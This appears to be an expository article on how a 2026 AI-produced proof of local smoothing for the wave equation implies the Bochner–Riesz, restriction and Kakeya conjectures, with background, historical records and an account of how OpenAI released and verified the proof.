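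*The square function estimates for cones in arbitrary dimensions and elliptic quadrics* (Temur, 2026) uses the current to prove the reverse square function estimate for the cone at p_c in every dimension, with a loss of (log 2R)^(5/p_c). The proof compares two energies, one from the current of the whole sum and the other from the sum of its pieces' currents. At auxiliary radius 1, the filter lets through only a bounded number of pieces, so the first energy is at most a constant times the second. Two comparisons between radii, like those in OpenAI's proof, then transfer this bound to the scale where the energies measure the waves.

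Temur obtained the same estimate for spheres, ellipsoids and elliptic paraboloids by slicing the cone with planes. Each slice is a surface with a quadratic equation. Temur notes that other surfaces that curve the same way in every direction would need a further perturbation argument, even though the coefficients in that problem do not vary from point to point.

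## What follows for Bochner–Riesz summation and Stein's restriction conjecture

In flat space, the local smoothing theorem settles two older problems about the Fourier transform. The Bochner–Riesz conjecture concerns how to rebuild a function from its frequencies. Elias Stein's restriction conjecture concerns the values of a Fourier transform on a curved surface. Analysts had solved both in the plane by the mid-1970s, but both were still open in every higher dimension before October 2026.

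Sogge's 1991 paper showed that local smoothing implies Bochner–Riesz in the plane, and Beltran and colleagues prove the implication in every dimension. Terence Tao's 1999 paper *The Bochner-Riesz conjecture implies the restriction conjecture* proves the implication stated in its title. The restriction conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture. In *The Work of Hong Wang* (2026), Sogge describes the four conjectures as a tower in each dimension, with local smoothing at the top.

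According to the news report by 杨, OpenAI presented the restriction and Kakeya conjectures as consequences of local smoothing. Xiangyu Wang cites the published literature for each implication. Mathematicians had proved these implications years earlier, and OpenAI's model proved the missing hypothesis, local smoothing. The implications are separate theorems, so a Lean proof of local smoothing does not verify them.

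### Rebuilding a function from a ball of frequencies

The Fourier inversion formula rebuilds a function f from all its frequencies. Let S_N f be the function rebuilt from only the frequencies with |ξ| ≤ N. If f is in L², then S_N f converges to f in the L² norm as N grows, by Plancherel's theorem. Marcel Riesz proved in 1928 that in one dimension, S_N f converges to f in the L^p norm for every f in L^p whenever 1 < p < ∞. Charles Fefferman proved in 1971 that in two or more dimensions, this holds only when p = 2.

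The difficulty comes from the sharp edge of the ball. The Bochner–Riesz means soften it with a power λ:

S_N^λ f(x) = (2π)^(−n) ∫_{|ξ|≤N} (1 − |ξ|²/N²)^λ f̂(ξ) e^(ix·ξ) dξ.

This λ is unrelated to the large constant in the auxiliary equation. With λ = 0.1, the new factor is 0.97 at half the radius, 0.68 at 99 percent of the radius, and zero at the edge. With λ = 1, the factor is only 0.02 at 99 percent of the radius.

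The Bochner–Riesz conjecture is that, for 1 ≤ p < ∞, S_N^λ f converges to f in L^p for every f in L^p whenever

λ > max(0, n|1/2 − 1/p| − 1/2).

All the balls are rescaled copies of one another, so it is enough to bound the operator S^λ for the ball of radius 1.

A short calculation shows where the threshold comes from. If f is a Schwartz function with f̂ = 1 on the unit ball, then S^λ f is the kernel of the operator, which decays like |x|^(−(n+1)/2−λ). The integral of its p-th power converges only if p((n+1)/2 + λ) > n, which is the same as

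λ > n(1/p − 1/2) − 1/2.

This gives the threshold for p < 2. By duality, the operator has the same norm on L^p as on L^(p′), where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1, so the condition for p > 2 follows.

Fefferman's theorem excludes λ = 0 for every p other than 2, but it does not exclude small positive λ. In Sogge's account, the sharp cutoff increases the L^p norm of the examples in the proof by a factor of only about (log N)^(1/2−1/p). Hickman's introduction *The Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) explains that this growth is too weak to overcome any softening of the cutoff's edge.

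For p ≥ 2, the expression n(1/2 − 1/p) − 1/2 equals (n−1)/2 − n/p, the loss of derivatives in the local smoothing theorem. This loss is zero at p_c = 2n/(n−1). In three dimensions, the Bochner–Riesz conjecture therefore allows every positive λ at p = 3, but requires λ > 1/4 at p = 4 and λ > 1/2 at p = 6.

### Writing the cutoff as an average of waves

The two numbers agree because the softened cutoff is a weighted integral of half-waves over time. Yung, in *Local smoothing implies spherical Bochner-Riesz*, works out the details of Sogge's argument at the critical exponent. For 0 < λ < 1 and any real number s, let s₊ be the larger of s and 0. Then

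s₊^λ = (1/c) ∫ (e^(−its) − 1) t^(−1−λ) dt,

where t runs over the whole real line, c is a nonzero constant that depends on λ, and a fixed choice of complex powers defines t^(−1−λ) for negative t. Setting s = 1 − |ξ| turns e^(−its) into e^(−it) e^(it|ξ|), and e^(it|ξ|) is the Fourier multiplier of a half-wave. The operator with multiplier (1 − |ξ|)₊^λ is therefore

f ↦ (1/c) ∫ (e^(−it) e^(it√−Δ) f − f) t^(−1−λ) dt.

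The true Bochner–Riesz multiplier has 1 − |ξ|² in place of 1 − |ξ|. Near |ξ| = 1, the two multipliers differ by the smooth factor (1 + |ξ|)^λ, which does not affect L^p boundedness.

The integral includes long times because the edge is a fine detail in frequency. Waves with |ξ| = 1 and |ξ| = 1.001 differ in phase by only one radian at time 1000, so it takes about that long to tell them apart.

We split the integral by the size of t to bound it. For |t| ≤ 1, a wave with frequencies of size at most about 1 changes by at most a constant times |t|, so the integrand is at most of order |t|^(−λ), whose integral over this range converges.

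For t between 2^k and 2^(k+1), shrink space and time by a factor of 2^k. The result is a wave of frequency up to about 2^k, observed from time 1 to time 2. By the local smoothing theorem, its averaged growth is at most of order

2^(k(σ+ε)), where σ = max(0, (n−1)/2 − n/p).

By Hölder's inequality, only this time average matters and not the largest norm at any one moment. The weight t^(−1−λ) has integral about 2^(−kλ) over this range of times, so the contributions from all k add up to at most a constant times

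Σ_k 2^(−k(λ−σ−ε)).

If λ > σ, the sum converges when ε is chosen smaller than λ − σ. This proves the conjectured bound for p ≥ p_c and 0 < λ < 1. Beltran and colleagues treat all positive λ similarly, by cutting the region near the edge into thin shells. Duality then gives the bound for p ≤ p_c′, and interpolation extends it to the exponents between p_c′ and p_c, where every positive λ is allowed.

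Peral's estimate for a single time would give a weaker result. It allows growth of 2^(k(n−1)(1/2−1/p)), so the sum converges only for λ > (n−1)(1/2 − 1/p). In three dimensions at p = 3, this means λ > 1/3. The averaged bound saves 1/p of a derivative, which lowers the threshold for λ by 1/p and removes this condition.

The same method shows that S_N^λ f(x) tends to f(x) at almost every x when p ≥ p_c and λ is above the threshold. This follows from a bound for the largest value of |S_N^λ f(x)| over all N, which Beltran and colleagues deduce from local smoothing. If N stays between 1 and 2, choosing the worst radius N separately at each x changes the time scale in the formula by at most a factor of 2. The estimate already integrates over all times, so it still applies. Splitting f into frequency ranges then extends the bound to all radii.

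A finer question is how the multiplier's norm depends on the width δ over which its edge is smoothed. *Mollified disc multipliers* (2026) studies this for discs in the plane and describes sharp results in three or more dimensions as completely out of reach until someone proved the Bochner–Riesz conjecture. OpenAI's annular estimate implies that the norm at p_c is at most a power of log(1/δ), but it does not determine the best power.

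### The Fourier transform on a sphere

If f is in L¹, its Fourier transform is continuous, so it has a definite value at every point. If f is only in L², its transform can be any function in L². Such a function has no definite values on a sphere, because a sphere has volume zero and changing the function there doesn't change any integral. The restriction problem is to find the exponents p between 1 and 2 for which the Fourier transform of a function in Lᵖ still has meaningful values on a sphere.

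For a flat surface the answer is none above 1. Write x = (x′, x_n), and let

f(x) = g(x′)/(1 + |x_n|)

for a Schwartz function g. This function is in L^p for every p > 1. On the plane ξ_n = 0, however, its Fourier transform would have to be ĝ(ξ′) times the integral of 1/(1 + |x_n|), which is infinite. Slow decay in one direction thus spoils the transform on a whole plane at once. On a sphere, the perpendicular direction changes from point to point, so decay in any one direction affects only a small part of the surface. Stein realized that curvature makes restriction possible for some p > 1.

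Analysts usually study the dual problem. For a function g on the unit sphere S, let

Eg(x) = ∫_S e^(ix·ξ) g(ξ) dσ(ξ),

where dσ measures surface area. This is a sum of oscillations that all have wavelength 2π and travel in different directions. Stein's conjecture is that

‖Eg‖_{L^p(ℝⁿ)} ≤ C ‖g‖_{L^q(S)} for p > 2n/(n−1) and q′ ≤ ((n−1)/(n+1)) p.

By duality, this means that every f in L^(p′) has a well-defined Fourier transform on the sphere, which belongs to L^(q′).

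Homfray, in *Lecture 6*, a set of notes on the problem, explains both conditions with examples. If g = 1, then |Eg| decays like |x|^(−(n−1)/2), apart from oscillation. Its p-th power has a finite integral only if p(n−1)/2 > n, which means p > p_c. (For a flat disc perpendicular to the x_n axis, |Eg| does not depend on x_n at all, so its norm is infinite for every finite p.)

For the other condition, let g be 1 on a cap of radius δ and 0 elsewhere. Then Eg is a wave packet. It has height about δ^(n−1) on a tube of length δ^(−2) and width δ^(−1), whose volume is δ^(−(n+1)). Its L^p norm is at least of order δ^(n−1−(n+1)/p), while the L^q norm of g is about δ^((n−1)/q). As δ shrinks, the inequality can hold only if

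(n+1)/p ≤ (n−1)/q′,

which is the second condition. At p = p_c the two conditions meet at q = p.

The Tomas–Stein theorem gives the estimate with q = 2 for p ≥ 2(n+1)/(n−1), which is p ≥ 4 in three dimensions. Its proof uses the decay of the sphere's Fourier transform and little information about how wave packets overlap. For 3 < p < 4, these overlaps are the main difficulty.

### How Bochner–Riesz implies restriction

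Tao's argument obtains the Fourier transform on the sphere by looking at S^λ f from far away. Apart from constants and a similar term with the opposite sign in the exponent, the kernel of S^λ at large distances is

e^(i|x−y|) |x − y|^(−(n+1)/2−λ).

Suppose that f vanishes outside a ball of radius √R around the origin, and consider a point x at distance about R. Expanding the distance from x to y gives

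|x − y| = |x| − y·(x/|x|) + O(|y|²/|x|).

The last term is bounded, because |y|² is at most R. If one ignores it, as Homfray does in a sketch of the proof, integrating the kernel against f gives

S^λ f(x) ≈ R^(−(n+1)/2−λ) e^(i|x|) f̂(x/|x|).

The point x/|x| lies on the unit sphere, so far from the origin S^λ f reproduces the restriction of f̂. Now integrate the p-th power over the region R ≤ |x| ≤ 2R, which has volume about Rⁿ. A bound for S^λ on L^p then implies

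R^(n/p − (n+1)/2 − λ) ‖f̂‖_{L^p(S)} ≤ C ‖f‖_p.

At p = 2n/(n+1), the dual of p_c, n/p equals (n+1)/2 and the first two terms in the exponent cancel. The Bochner–Riesz conjecture allows every λ > 0 at this exponent, so

‖f̂‖_{L^p(S)} ≤ C R^λ ‖f‖_p

for every function in a ball of radius √R. This is the restriction estimate with an arbitrarily small power loss. Tao showed that such estimates on balls imply estimates on all of space without any loss, if one moves slightly away from the critical exponent. The reason is that oscillations from a sphere decay with distance, so pieces of a function that are very far apart hardly interact. Since the conjecture excludes p_c itself, moving away from it costs nothing.

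Tao's survey *Recent progress on the restriction conjecture* calls restriction, in some sense, the "scattering limit" of Bochner–Riesz. In a scattering experiment, a distant detector records how much radiation leaves a source in each direction. Here f is the source, and f̂(x/|x|) is what the detector records in the direction x/|x|.

### The earlier records

Lennart Carleson and Per Sjölin proved the Bochner–Riesz conjecture in the plane in 1972, and Fefferman and Antoni Zygmund settled the restriction conjecture there. In higher dimensions, progress on both problems was slow. It was also mostly parallel, because the same methods usually apply to both.

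In three dimensions, Larry Guth proved the restriction estimate for p > 3.25 with polynomial partitioning. He cut space along the zero set of a polynomial into cells with about equal shares of the integral of |Eg|^p, and used algebraic geometry to control how tubes cross between cells. Hong Wang lowered the bound to 3 + 3/13, or about 3.23, by studying arrangements of tubes that resemble brooms.

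Hong Wang and Shukun Wu (2024), in *Restriction estimates using decoupling theorems and two-ends Furstenberg inequalities*, proved restriction estimates for p > 22/7 (about 3.14). They used a refined form of decoupling to control oscillation. To control how tubes meet, they used inequalities about sets of marked balls along each tube that do not cluster in one short piece of it. They also conjectured an inequality of this type that would imply the full restriction conjecture, and proved their conjecture in the plane.

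Guo, Oh, Hong Wang, Wu and Zhang showed in *The Bochner-Riesz problem* (2021) that the techniques behind Guth's results carry over to Bochner–Riesz, which gave the conjecture for p ≥ 3.25 in three dimensions. In September 2026, Sogge still credited them with the best known results on the problem.

In four dimensions the critical exponent is 8/3, or about 2.667. Guth (2018) proved restriction for p > 2.8, and three later improvements lowered the bound to about 2.7968. Moreira (2026), in *Refinements on the Restriction and Kakeya problems range in $\mathbb{R}^4$*, lowered it to 2 + 356/447, or about 2.7964, and obtained the same range for Bochner–Riesz. The proof combines three estimates for how many tubes can meet at a point, one of which uses tubes that cluster near planes. All the work after Guth's paper closed less than 3 percent of the gap between 2.8 and 8/3.

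| Dimension n | Critical exponent p_c | Restriction by earlier methods | Bochner–Riesz by earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | p > 4 | p ≥ 4 |
| 3 | 3 | p > 3.143 | p ≥ 3.25 |
| 4 | 2.667 | p > 2.7964 | p ≥ 2.7964 |

In three dimensions, the critical exponent is p = 3. The Bochner–Riesz threshold at p = 3.25 is 1/13, and interpolating between that result and p = 2 proves convergence in L³ only for λ > 1/15. The new theorem implies convergence in L³ for every λ > 0.

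In three dimensions, the Fourier transform of every function in L^1.48 now has a well-defined restriction to the sphere, and this restriction belongs to L^1.54. The exponent dual to 1.48 is about 3.08, which lies between 3 and the earlier record of 22/7.

### What holds in every dimension, and on which surfaces

For every n ≥ 2, the Bochner–Riesz means for balls converge in L^p under the conjectured condition on λ, and restriction to the sphere holds in Stein's full range. This settles L^p convergence for balls except at the borderline values of λ.

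Restriction estimates also carry over from spheres to ellipsoids, because a linear change of variables turns one into the other. Beltran and colleagues include paraboloids among the surfaces for which Bochner–Riesz implies restriction. A spherical cap of radius δ, stretched by 1/δ along the surface and by 1/δ² in height, approaches a piece of a paraboloid as δ shrinks. If q′ = ((n−1)/(n+1)) p, the powers of δ cancel, so the restriction estimate holds with the same constant for the stretched caps and, in the limit, for the paraboloid. For paraboloids, Anthony Carbery also proved the converse, that restriction implies a suitable form of Bochner–Riesz.

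Stein's conjecture is broader than this. Moreira states it for every compact, twice continuously differentiable surface that curves the same way in all directions, and proves the four-dimensional bound for all of them. OpenAI's theorem does not automatically cover these surfaces. *A note on the $L^p$ integrability of a class of Bôchner-Riesz kernels* (2020) discusses both problems for much more general surfaces, but the implication it credits to Tao is only for the sphere.

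The obstacle already appears in the first step. To soften the edge of a region other than a ball, one would replace |ξ| by a function ρ(ξ) that equals 1 on the region's boundary and grows along each ray in proportion to the distance from the origin. The formula would then contain the multipliers e^(itρ(ξ)) instead of the half-wave multipliers e^(it|ξ|), so one would need local smoothing for a different cone. OpenAI's current depends on the standard cone's quadratic equation. Linear changes of variables keep that equation quadratic, but a general ρ does not satisfy a quadratic equation. The argument is even further from covering saddle-shaped surfaces, because no linear change of variables turns a sphere into one.

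## What follows for the Kakeya conjecture

The restriction conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, the last statement in the chain that begins with local smoothing. The Kakeya conjecture is the geometric statement that a set containing a line segment of length one in every direction of n-dimensional space must have dimension n. It had been proved for n = 2 and n = 3, and the proof of local smoothing now establishes it in every dimension.

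### A needle that turns in almost no area

In 1917, Sōichi Kakeya asked for the smallest region of the plane in which a needle of length 1 can turn through a full circle. A needle that spins about its midpoint sweeps out a disc of area π/4, or about 0.79. An equilateral triangle of height 1 also works and has area about 0.58. Kakeya conjectured that the smallest region was a deltoid, a three-pointed shape with sides that curve inward, which has area π/8, or about 0.39. Sogge points out that a car making a three-point turn sweeps out roughly this shape.

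There is no smallest area. In 1919 Abram Besicovitch, who was studying integrals of functions of two variables and did not know of Kakeya's question, constructed a plane set of area zero that contains a unit segment in every direction. A simplified version of the construction cuts a triangle from its top corner to its base and slides the two halves over each other. The new figure contains segments in the same directions but has less area. After ℓ rounds of cutting and sliding, the area is about 1/ℓ, and a limiting argument then gives a set of area zero. In 1928 Besicovitch combined this construction with an idea of Gyula Pál's to show that a needle can turn continuously within a figure of arbitrarily small positive area.

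Mathematicians now use "Kakeya set" for any closed and bounded set that contains a unit segment in every direction. Kakeya sets of volume zero exist in every dimension n ≥ 2, because the product of Besicovitch's plane set and a cube in the other n−2 coordinates is such a set.

The answer changes if the needle has a thickness δ. *Rotating needles in space* (Tao, 2026) describes results of Antonio Córdoba and Uri Keich that together show that the smallest area containing a 1 × δ rectangle in every direction is about 1/log(1/δ). A needle of thickness 10^(−100) still needs an area of about 1/100. The area tends to zero, but more slowly than any positive power of δ. The Kakeya conjecture is that the corresponding volume in higher dimensions also tends to zero more slowly than any positive power of δ.

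### Dimension and overlap

For a set K, let N(δ) be the smallest number of balls of radius δ that cover it. N(δ) is about 1/δ for a segment and about 1/δ² for a square. The Minkowski dimension of K is the limit of log N(δ)/log(1/δ) as δ tends to zero, when this limit exists. Since each ball has volume of order δⁿ, a Kakeya set has Minkowski dimension n exactly when its δ-neighborhood has volume at least c_ε δ^ε for every ε > 0.

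Hausdorff dimension allows balls of different sizes in the same cover. The Hausdorff dimension of K is the infimum of the numbers s for which K can be covered by balls of radii r_i with Σ r_i^s as small as desired. The two dimensions can differ. The rational numbers between 0 and 1 have Minkowski dimension 1, because finitely many intervals of equal length that cover them must also cover almost all of [0, 1]. Their Hausdorff dimension is 0, because they can be listed and covered by intervals that shrink rapidly. Hausdorff dimension is never larger than Minkowski dimension, so the Hausdorff form of the Kakeya conjecture is stronger.

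A third form is stronger still. Let a δ-tube be a tube of length 1 and radius δ, with volume |T| of order δ^(n−1). There is room for about δ^(−(n−1)) directions at least δ apart, so a family with one tube in each direction has total volume of order 1. Let m(x) be the number of tubes that contain the point x. The maximal function conjecture is that

∫ m(x)^(n/(n−1)) dx ≤ C_ε δ^(−ε) Σ|T|

for every family of δ-tubes whose directions are at least δ apart. If the tubes are disjoint, the integral equals Σ|T|, so the conjecture limits how much overlap can increase it. The name comes from an equivalent bound for a function that assigns to each direction the largest average of |f| over a δ-tube in that direction.

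The conjecture also covers sets that contain only part of each tube. Suppose one marks a part Y(T) of each tube with at least a fraction λ of its volume. Hölder's inequality then gives

|∪ Y(T)| ≥ c_ε δ^ε λⁿ Σ|T|.

The power λⁿ is the best possible. If a full family of tubes passes through the origin, and the marked part of each tube is the part within distance λ of the origin, then the marked parts fill a ball of volume about λⁿ.

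The case λ = 1 gives the Minkowski form. For the Hausdorff form, one sorts the balls of a cover by radius, so that group k contains the balls of radius near 2^(−k). Because the sum of 1/k² converges, every segment has some group that covers at least about 1/k² of its length. A single value of k works for at least about 1/k² of all directions. With δ = 2^(−k), one can then apply the inequality with λ of order 1/(log(1/δ))². Any fixed power of this λ is larger than δ^ε when δ is small, so the Hausdorff form would follow even if the inequality had a much higher power of λ in place of λⁿ.

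### Why an estimate for waves controls tubes

Fefferman found the first link between Kakeya sets and Fourier analysis in his 1971 theorem on sharp frequency cutoffs. He put wave packets in N disjoint thin rectangles and chose their frequencies on the edge of the cutoff disc. The cutoff removes about half of each packet's frequencies, so the packet spreads beyond its rectangle. He arranged the rectangles so that the lengthened packets overlap in one of Besicovitch's figures, with area about 1/log N. Because the packets then occupy less area, their L^p norm grows for p > 2. If a Kakeya set in R^n had dimension below n, a similar construction would disprove the Bochner–Riesz conjecture for some p near 2.

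Xiangyu Wang credits William Beckner, Carbery, Stephen Semmes and Fernando Soria with the step from restriction to Kakeya. Sogge credits Bourgain's 1991 paper with the version for Hausdorff dimension. The main idea is to put one wave packet in each tube and give the packets random signs.

Take p slightly larger than p_c = 2n/(n−1). The restriction conjecture then gives

∫ |Eg|^p dx ≤ C ∫_S |g|^p dσ,

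where Eg is the sum of oscillations with frequencies on the unit sphere S. Choose disjoint caps of radius about δ on the sphere, one for each tube. Let g be an oscillation of height 1 on each cap. The cap determines the direction of the packet, and the oscillation determines its position. As in the earlier example of a single cap, each packet has height about δ^(n−1) on a tube of length δ^(−2) and width δ^(−1). Shrinking space by a factor of δ² turns these into δ-tubes, in any positions one likes.

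Now multiply each packet by a random sign. This does not change |g|, so the right side is still of order Σ|T|. On the left, the cross terms cancel on average, and Khinchin's inequality gives a typical height of δ^(n−1) √m at a point in m tubes. Since the change of scale multiplies volumes by δ^(−2n), the estimate becomes

δ^(p(n−1)−2n) ∫ m^(p/2) dx ≤ C Σ|T|.

At p = p_c, the exponent of δ is zero and p/2 equals n/(n−1). The restriction conjecture excludes p_c itself, but for p slightly above p_c the exponent is still close to zero. Since m is a whole number, m^(n/(n−1)) is at most m^(p/2) for these p. This proves the maximal function conjecture.

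For n = 3 and δ = 1/1000, the family has about a million packets, each about 10^(−6) high. Where 100 of them meet, their combined height is typically about 10^(−5). If the tubes overlapped heavily, Eg would be too large in L³ for the restriction estimate to hold.

The calculation gives a weaker dimension bound when p is not close to p_c. In three dimensions, the earlier restriction record of p > 22/7 implies only that Kakeya sets have dimension at least 5/2, which Wolff had proved geometrically in 1995.

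Local smoothing can also control moving packets without using restriction. *The square function estimate for the cone in four dimensions* applies it to randomly signed packets in three space dimensions. At frequency 1/h, each packet is a plate of width √h and thickness h, and it traces out a plank in space-time as it moves. Local smoothing bounds the overlap of the planks in terms of the overlap of the plates at time 0, and a theorem of Francesco Di Plinio and Ioannis Parissis bounds the plates' overlap.

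### What geometry had shown

Roy Davies proved the Kakeya conjecture in the plane in 1971, and Córdoba later proved the maximal function form there by counting pairs of tubes. Two 1 × δ rectangles at an angle α overlap in an area of at most about δ²/α. For a given rectangle, the others make angles of about δ, 2δ, 3δ and so on, so its total overlap with them is at most

δ² (1/δ + 1/(2δ) + 1/(3δ) + …) ≈ δ log(1/δ).

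There are about 1/δ rectangles, so the integral of m² is at most of order log(1/δ).

In three dimensions the number of directions rises to about 1/δ². The same count allows a typical point to lie in as many as 1/δ tubes, but only if almost every pair of tubes meets. Most pairs of lines in space do not meet, and later work used this more and more precisely. Wolff's bound relies on the fact that if two lines meet at a point, a third line that crosses both elsewhere must lie in their plane.

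The table follows Tao's account of how the bounds improved. An overlap of δ^(−a) corresponds to a dimension of at least 3 − a.

| Result in three dimensions | Lower bound for the dimension | Largest overlap allowed | Overlap at δ = 10^(−6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting pairs of tubes | 2 | δ^(−1) | 1,000,000 |
| Bourgain, 1991 | 7/3 | δ^(−2/3) | 10,000 |
| Wolff, 1995 | 5/2 | δ^(−1/2) | 1,000 |
| Katz, Łaba and Tao, 2000 | 5/2 + 10^(−10) | δ^(−1/2+10^(−10)) | just under 1,000 |
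| Hong Wang and Zahl, 2025 | 3 | δ^(−ε) for every ε > 0 | depends on constants |

Nets Katz, Izabella Łaba and Tao proved their bound for Minkowski dimension. Katz and Zahl later obtained a similar small improvement for Hausdorff dimension.

Wolff's argument gives a bound of (n+2)/2 in n dimensions, which is 3 when n = 4. Katz and Zahl raised the four-dimensional bound to 3.059. In high dimensions, an earlier bound of Katz and Tao, (2−√2)(n−4) + 3, is better than Wolff's. For n = 100, it gives about 59 and Wolff's gives 51, both far from the conjectured 100. In *The Kakeya conjecture in R3*, Guth (2026) described the conjecture as open in every dimension from four up.

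### Wang and Zahl's proof in three dimensions

The theorem of Hong Wang and Zahl (2025), in *Volume estimates for unions of convex sets, and the Kakeya set conjecture*, does not require the tubes to point in different directions. It requires only that they do not cluster: a box with sides a, b and 2 may contain at most 100ab/δ² of them. The total volume of the tubes in any box is then at most a constant times the volume of the box. Tubes with directions at least δ apart satisfy this condition, and so do disjoint parallel tubes. For such families in three dimensions, Wang and Zahl proved that

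|∪ Y(T)| ≥ δ^ε λ^M Σ|T|

for small δ, where M depends on ε. This is enough for both the Minkowski and Hausdorff forms.

The proof is by contradiction and compares the tubes at many scales. Guth defines β as the smallest exponent for which a typical point always lies in at most about (number of tubes)^β tubes, and supposes that β > 0. Guth then takes a family that overlaps as much as β allows and thickens its tubes to a radius ρ between δ and 1. The number of thin tubes through a point is at most the number of thick tubes through it times the number of thin tubes through it inside one thick tube.

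In the "sticky" case, tubes with similar directions also lie close together, and both factors come from smaller problems of the same kind. The bounds for the two factors multiply to exactly the original bound, so every inequality must be nearly an equality. Inside a small ball, the thin tubes from each thick tube passing through it must therefore fill almost the same set. This forces the set to consist of parallel slabs of thickness δ, called grains.

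The slope of the grains changes along each tube, and further comparisons show that it must vary somewhat like complex conjugation. Such an arrangement exists over the complex numbers. The surface |z₁|² + |z₂|² − |z₃|² = 1 in three complex dimensions contains infinitely many complex lines through each point. Tubes around these lines do not cluster in convex sets, yet a typical point lies in about 1/δ of them. The example relies on the real numbers forming a subring of half the dimension inside the complex numbers, and the real line has no comparable subring. Related quantitative results by Tuomas Orponen, Pablo Shmerkin and Hong Wang rule out the arrangement for real tubes.

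Katz and Tao had outlined much of this argument by 2014, but they could not show that the worst case was sticky. In a non-sticky family, the thick tubes may overlap heavily while the thin tubes inside each one are sparse. Wang and Zahl sorted the thin tubes into boxes so that the tubes spread evenly through each box and the boxes do not cluster. In the difficult case the boxes are flat, with one side much shorter than the next. Flat boxes satisfy stronger overlap bounds than tubes do, which improves the estimate slightly. Repeating the argument, starting from Wolff's bound, lowers the exponent to zero.

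The full proof fills three papers and more than 300 pages, by Sogge's count. Guth, Wang and Zahl have since shortened it in *A streamlined proof of the Kakeya set conjecture in ℝ³* (2026). That paper also lists two projects to formalize the theorem or its sticky case in Lean.

### What is new in each dimension

The maximal function form of the Kakeya conjecture, with the power λⁿ, now follows from local smoothing in every dimension n ≥ 2. Kakeya sets in ℝⁿ therefore have Hausdorff and Minkowski dimension n. The maximal function form and both dimension results are new for n ≥ 4.

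In three dimensions, the new part is the maximal function form. Wang and Zahl wrote that they had not resolved it, because their estimate has λ^M, with M unspecified, instead of the required λ³. The difference matters when the marked parts are small. If λ = 1/100, then λ³ is 10^(−6), but λ^M would be 10^(−20) if M were 10. In June 2025, *Equivalence of linear and trilinear Kakeya conjectures in three dimensions* still treated this form as a conjecture and proved it equivalent to a statement about three separate families of tubes, so that statement now follows too.

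The three-dimensional case may slightly predate the October proof. *The square function estimate for the cone in four dimensions* cites an OpenAI manuscript of September 2026 for local smoothing in three dimensions at the critical exponent. Together with the known implications, that local smoothing result already gives the maximal function form for n = 3.

OpenAI's result implies that Kakeya sets in three dimensions have dimension 3, but it does not imply Wang and Zahl's theorem about tubes, which allows many tubes in the same direction. 爱范儿's news report *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe their breakthrough as a special case of OpenAI's result. With k tubes in one direction, the random-sign argument puts k oscillations on the same cap, so g has a typical height of √k there. In three dimensions, this multiplies the integral of |g|³ by k^(3/2) but the total volume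 of the tubes only by k. The extra √k can be as large as a power of 1/δ, so the argument does not recover the theorem about tubes.

The Kakeya conjecture also matters in number theory. Tao explains that Bourgain used Besicovitch's construction to disprove the strongest form of a conjecture by Hugh Montgomery about the size of sums Σ a_n n^(it) with bounded coefficients. Arithmetic progressions take the place of tubes in that argument. The construction does not disprove a weaker form of Montgomery's conjecture because it compresses tubes by only a logarithmic factor. A counterexample to the Kakeya conjecture would have disproved the weaker form as well.

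### Two different explanations

Wang and Zahl's proof shows that tubes in three dimensions can overlap heavily only if many of them cluster in a convex set. It also describes the structure that a counterexample would need and identifies the property of the real numbers that rules out that structure.

OpenAI's proof does not determine whether a family of tubes is sticky or forms grains, and its conservation law has the same form in every dimension. The bound on tubes uses only a small part of the theorem, because random signs remove the interference that makes local smoothing difficult in general. The complex example does not contradict this argument, because the step from waves to tubes does not apply to complex tubes. A wave packet stays near a one-dimensional real line, but a complex line is a two-dimensional real plane.

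The September manuscript was closer to the geometric approach. According to *The square function estimate for the cone in four dimensions*, one of the manuscript's theorems bounds how strongly a wave's energy can concentrate later, given how concentrated it is at the start. The measure of initial concentration includes energy that travels close to a quadratic surface and nearly tangent to it. The complex example is also a quadratic surface, one filled with lines.

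In August 2026, Tao expected Hong Wang's approach to bring progress on restriction, Bochner–Riesz and local smoothing, or even solve them. The plan was to isolate the underlying problem about tubes, solve its sticky case, and extend the result by induction on scales. OpenAI's proof went in the opposite direction, deriving the result about tubes from the one about waves.

No one appears to have published a direct geometric proof for n ≥ 4 as of early December 2026. One could start from the sum of the packets' separate currents, which Temur used for the square function estimate. This sum is still positive and conserved but has no interference terms, so it might bound the overlap of tubes without random signs.

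## How the proof was produced, released and checked

OpenAI's model completed the proof in ordinary mathematical prose on 18 October 2026, and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day. According to 杨, the company then asked outside experts how it might work with mathematicians on the result, and they advised it to publish the proof directly. On 26 October OpenAI announced the theorem and published both versions in its public GitHub repository.

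OpenAI had used the same method for a set of papers it released on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems in that release. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published by OpenAI, says that the company consulted an advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI also set up procedures for revising and citing the papers, and promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

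One of the October papers, manuscript 074, was already about the Kakeya conjecture. 苗正 (2026) reported in *王虹靠三维挂谷拿菲尔兹奖，OpenAI用3小时就解决了四维版？* that it covered the maximal function form in three dimensions and the Hausdorff dimension of Kakeya sets in four dimensions. According to its text, the manuscript builds on Hong Wang's work. The local smoothing theorem, published twenty days later, implies both results.

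OpenAI announced two other results on 26 October. One was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. OpenAI published this proof and asked Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams to lead a group to verify and explain it. The other was a proof that quantum chromodynamics exists as a mathematical theory. OpenAI withheld this proof and let a group of five experts, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, decide how to publish it.

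OpenAI calls experts in this role "shepherds". 杨's account names all eight shepherds for the other two results, but nobody who advised on local smoothing. According to Hunt (2026), in *OpenAI Says Exponential Time Hypothesis Falls to 377 Math Results*, OpenAI acknowledged as a drawback that its choice of the first shepherds influences who else takes part and gives some researchers information before others. For local smoothing, any early access to information lasted about a week at most, since the Lean version dates from 19 October and everyone could read the files from 26 October.

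### What OpenAI disclosed about the model

The model has no public name. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalog of part of the 6 October release, repeats the repository's statement that an unreleased internal model produced the cataloged manuscripts. OpenAI, in its statement on that release, linked the model to its earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that this work had used 10,000 autonomous AI agents. The accounts of the 26 October announcement do not specify whether the same model proved local smoothing, or whether one agent or many worked on it.

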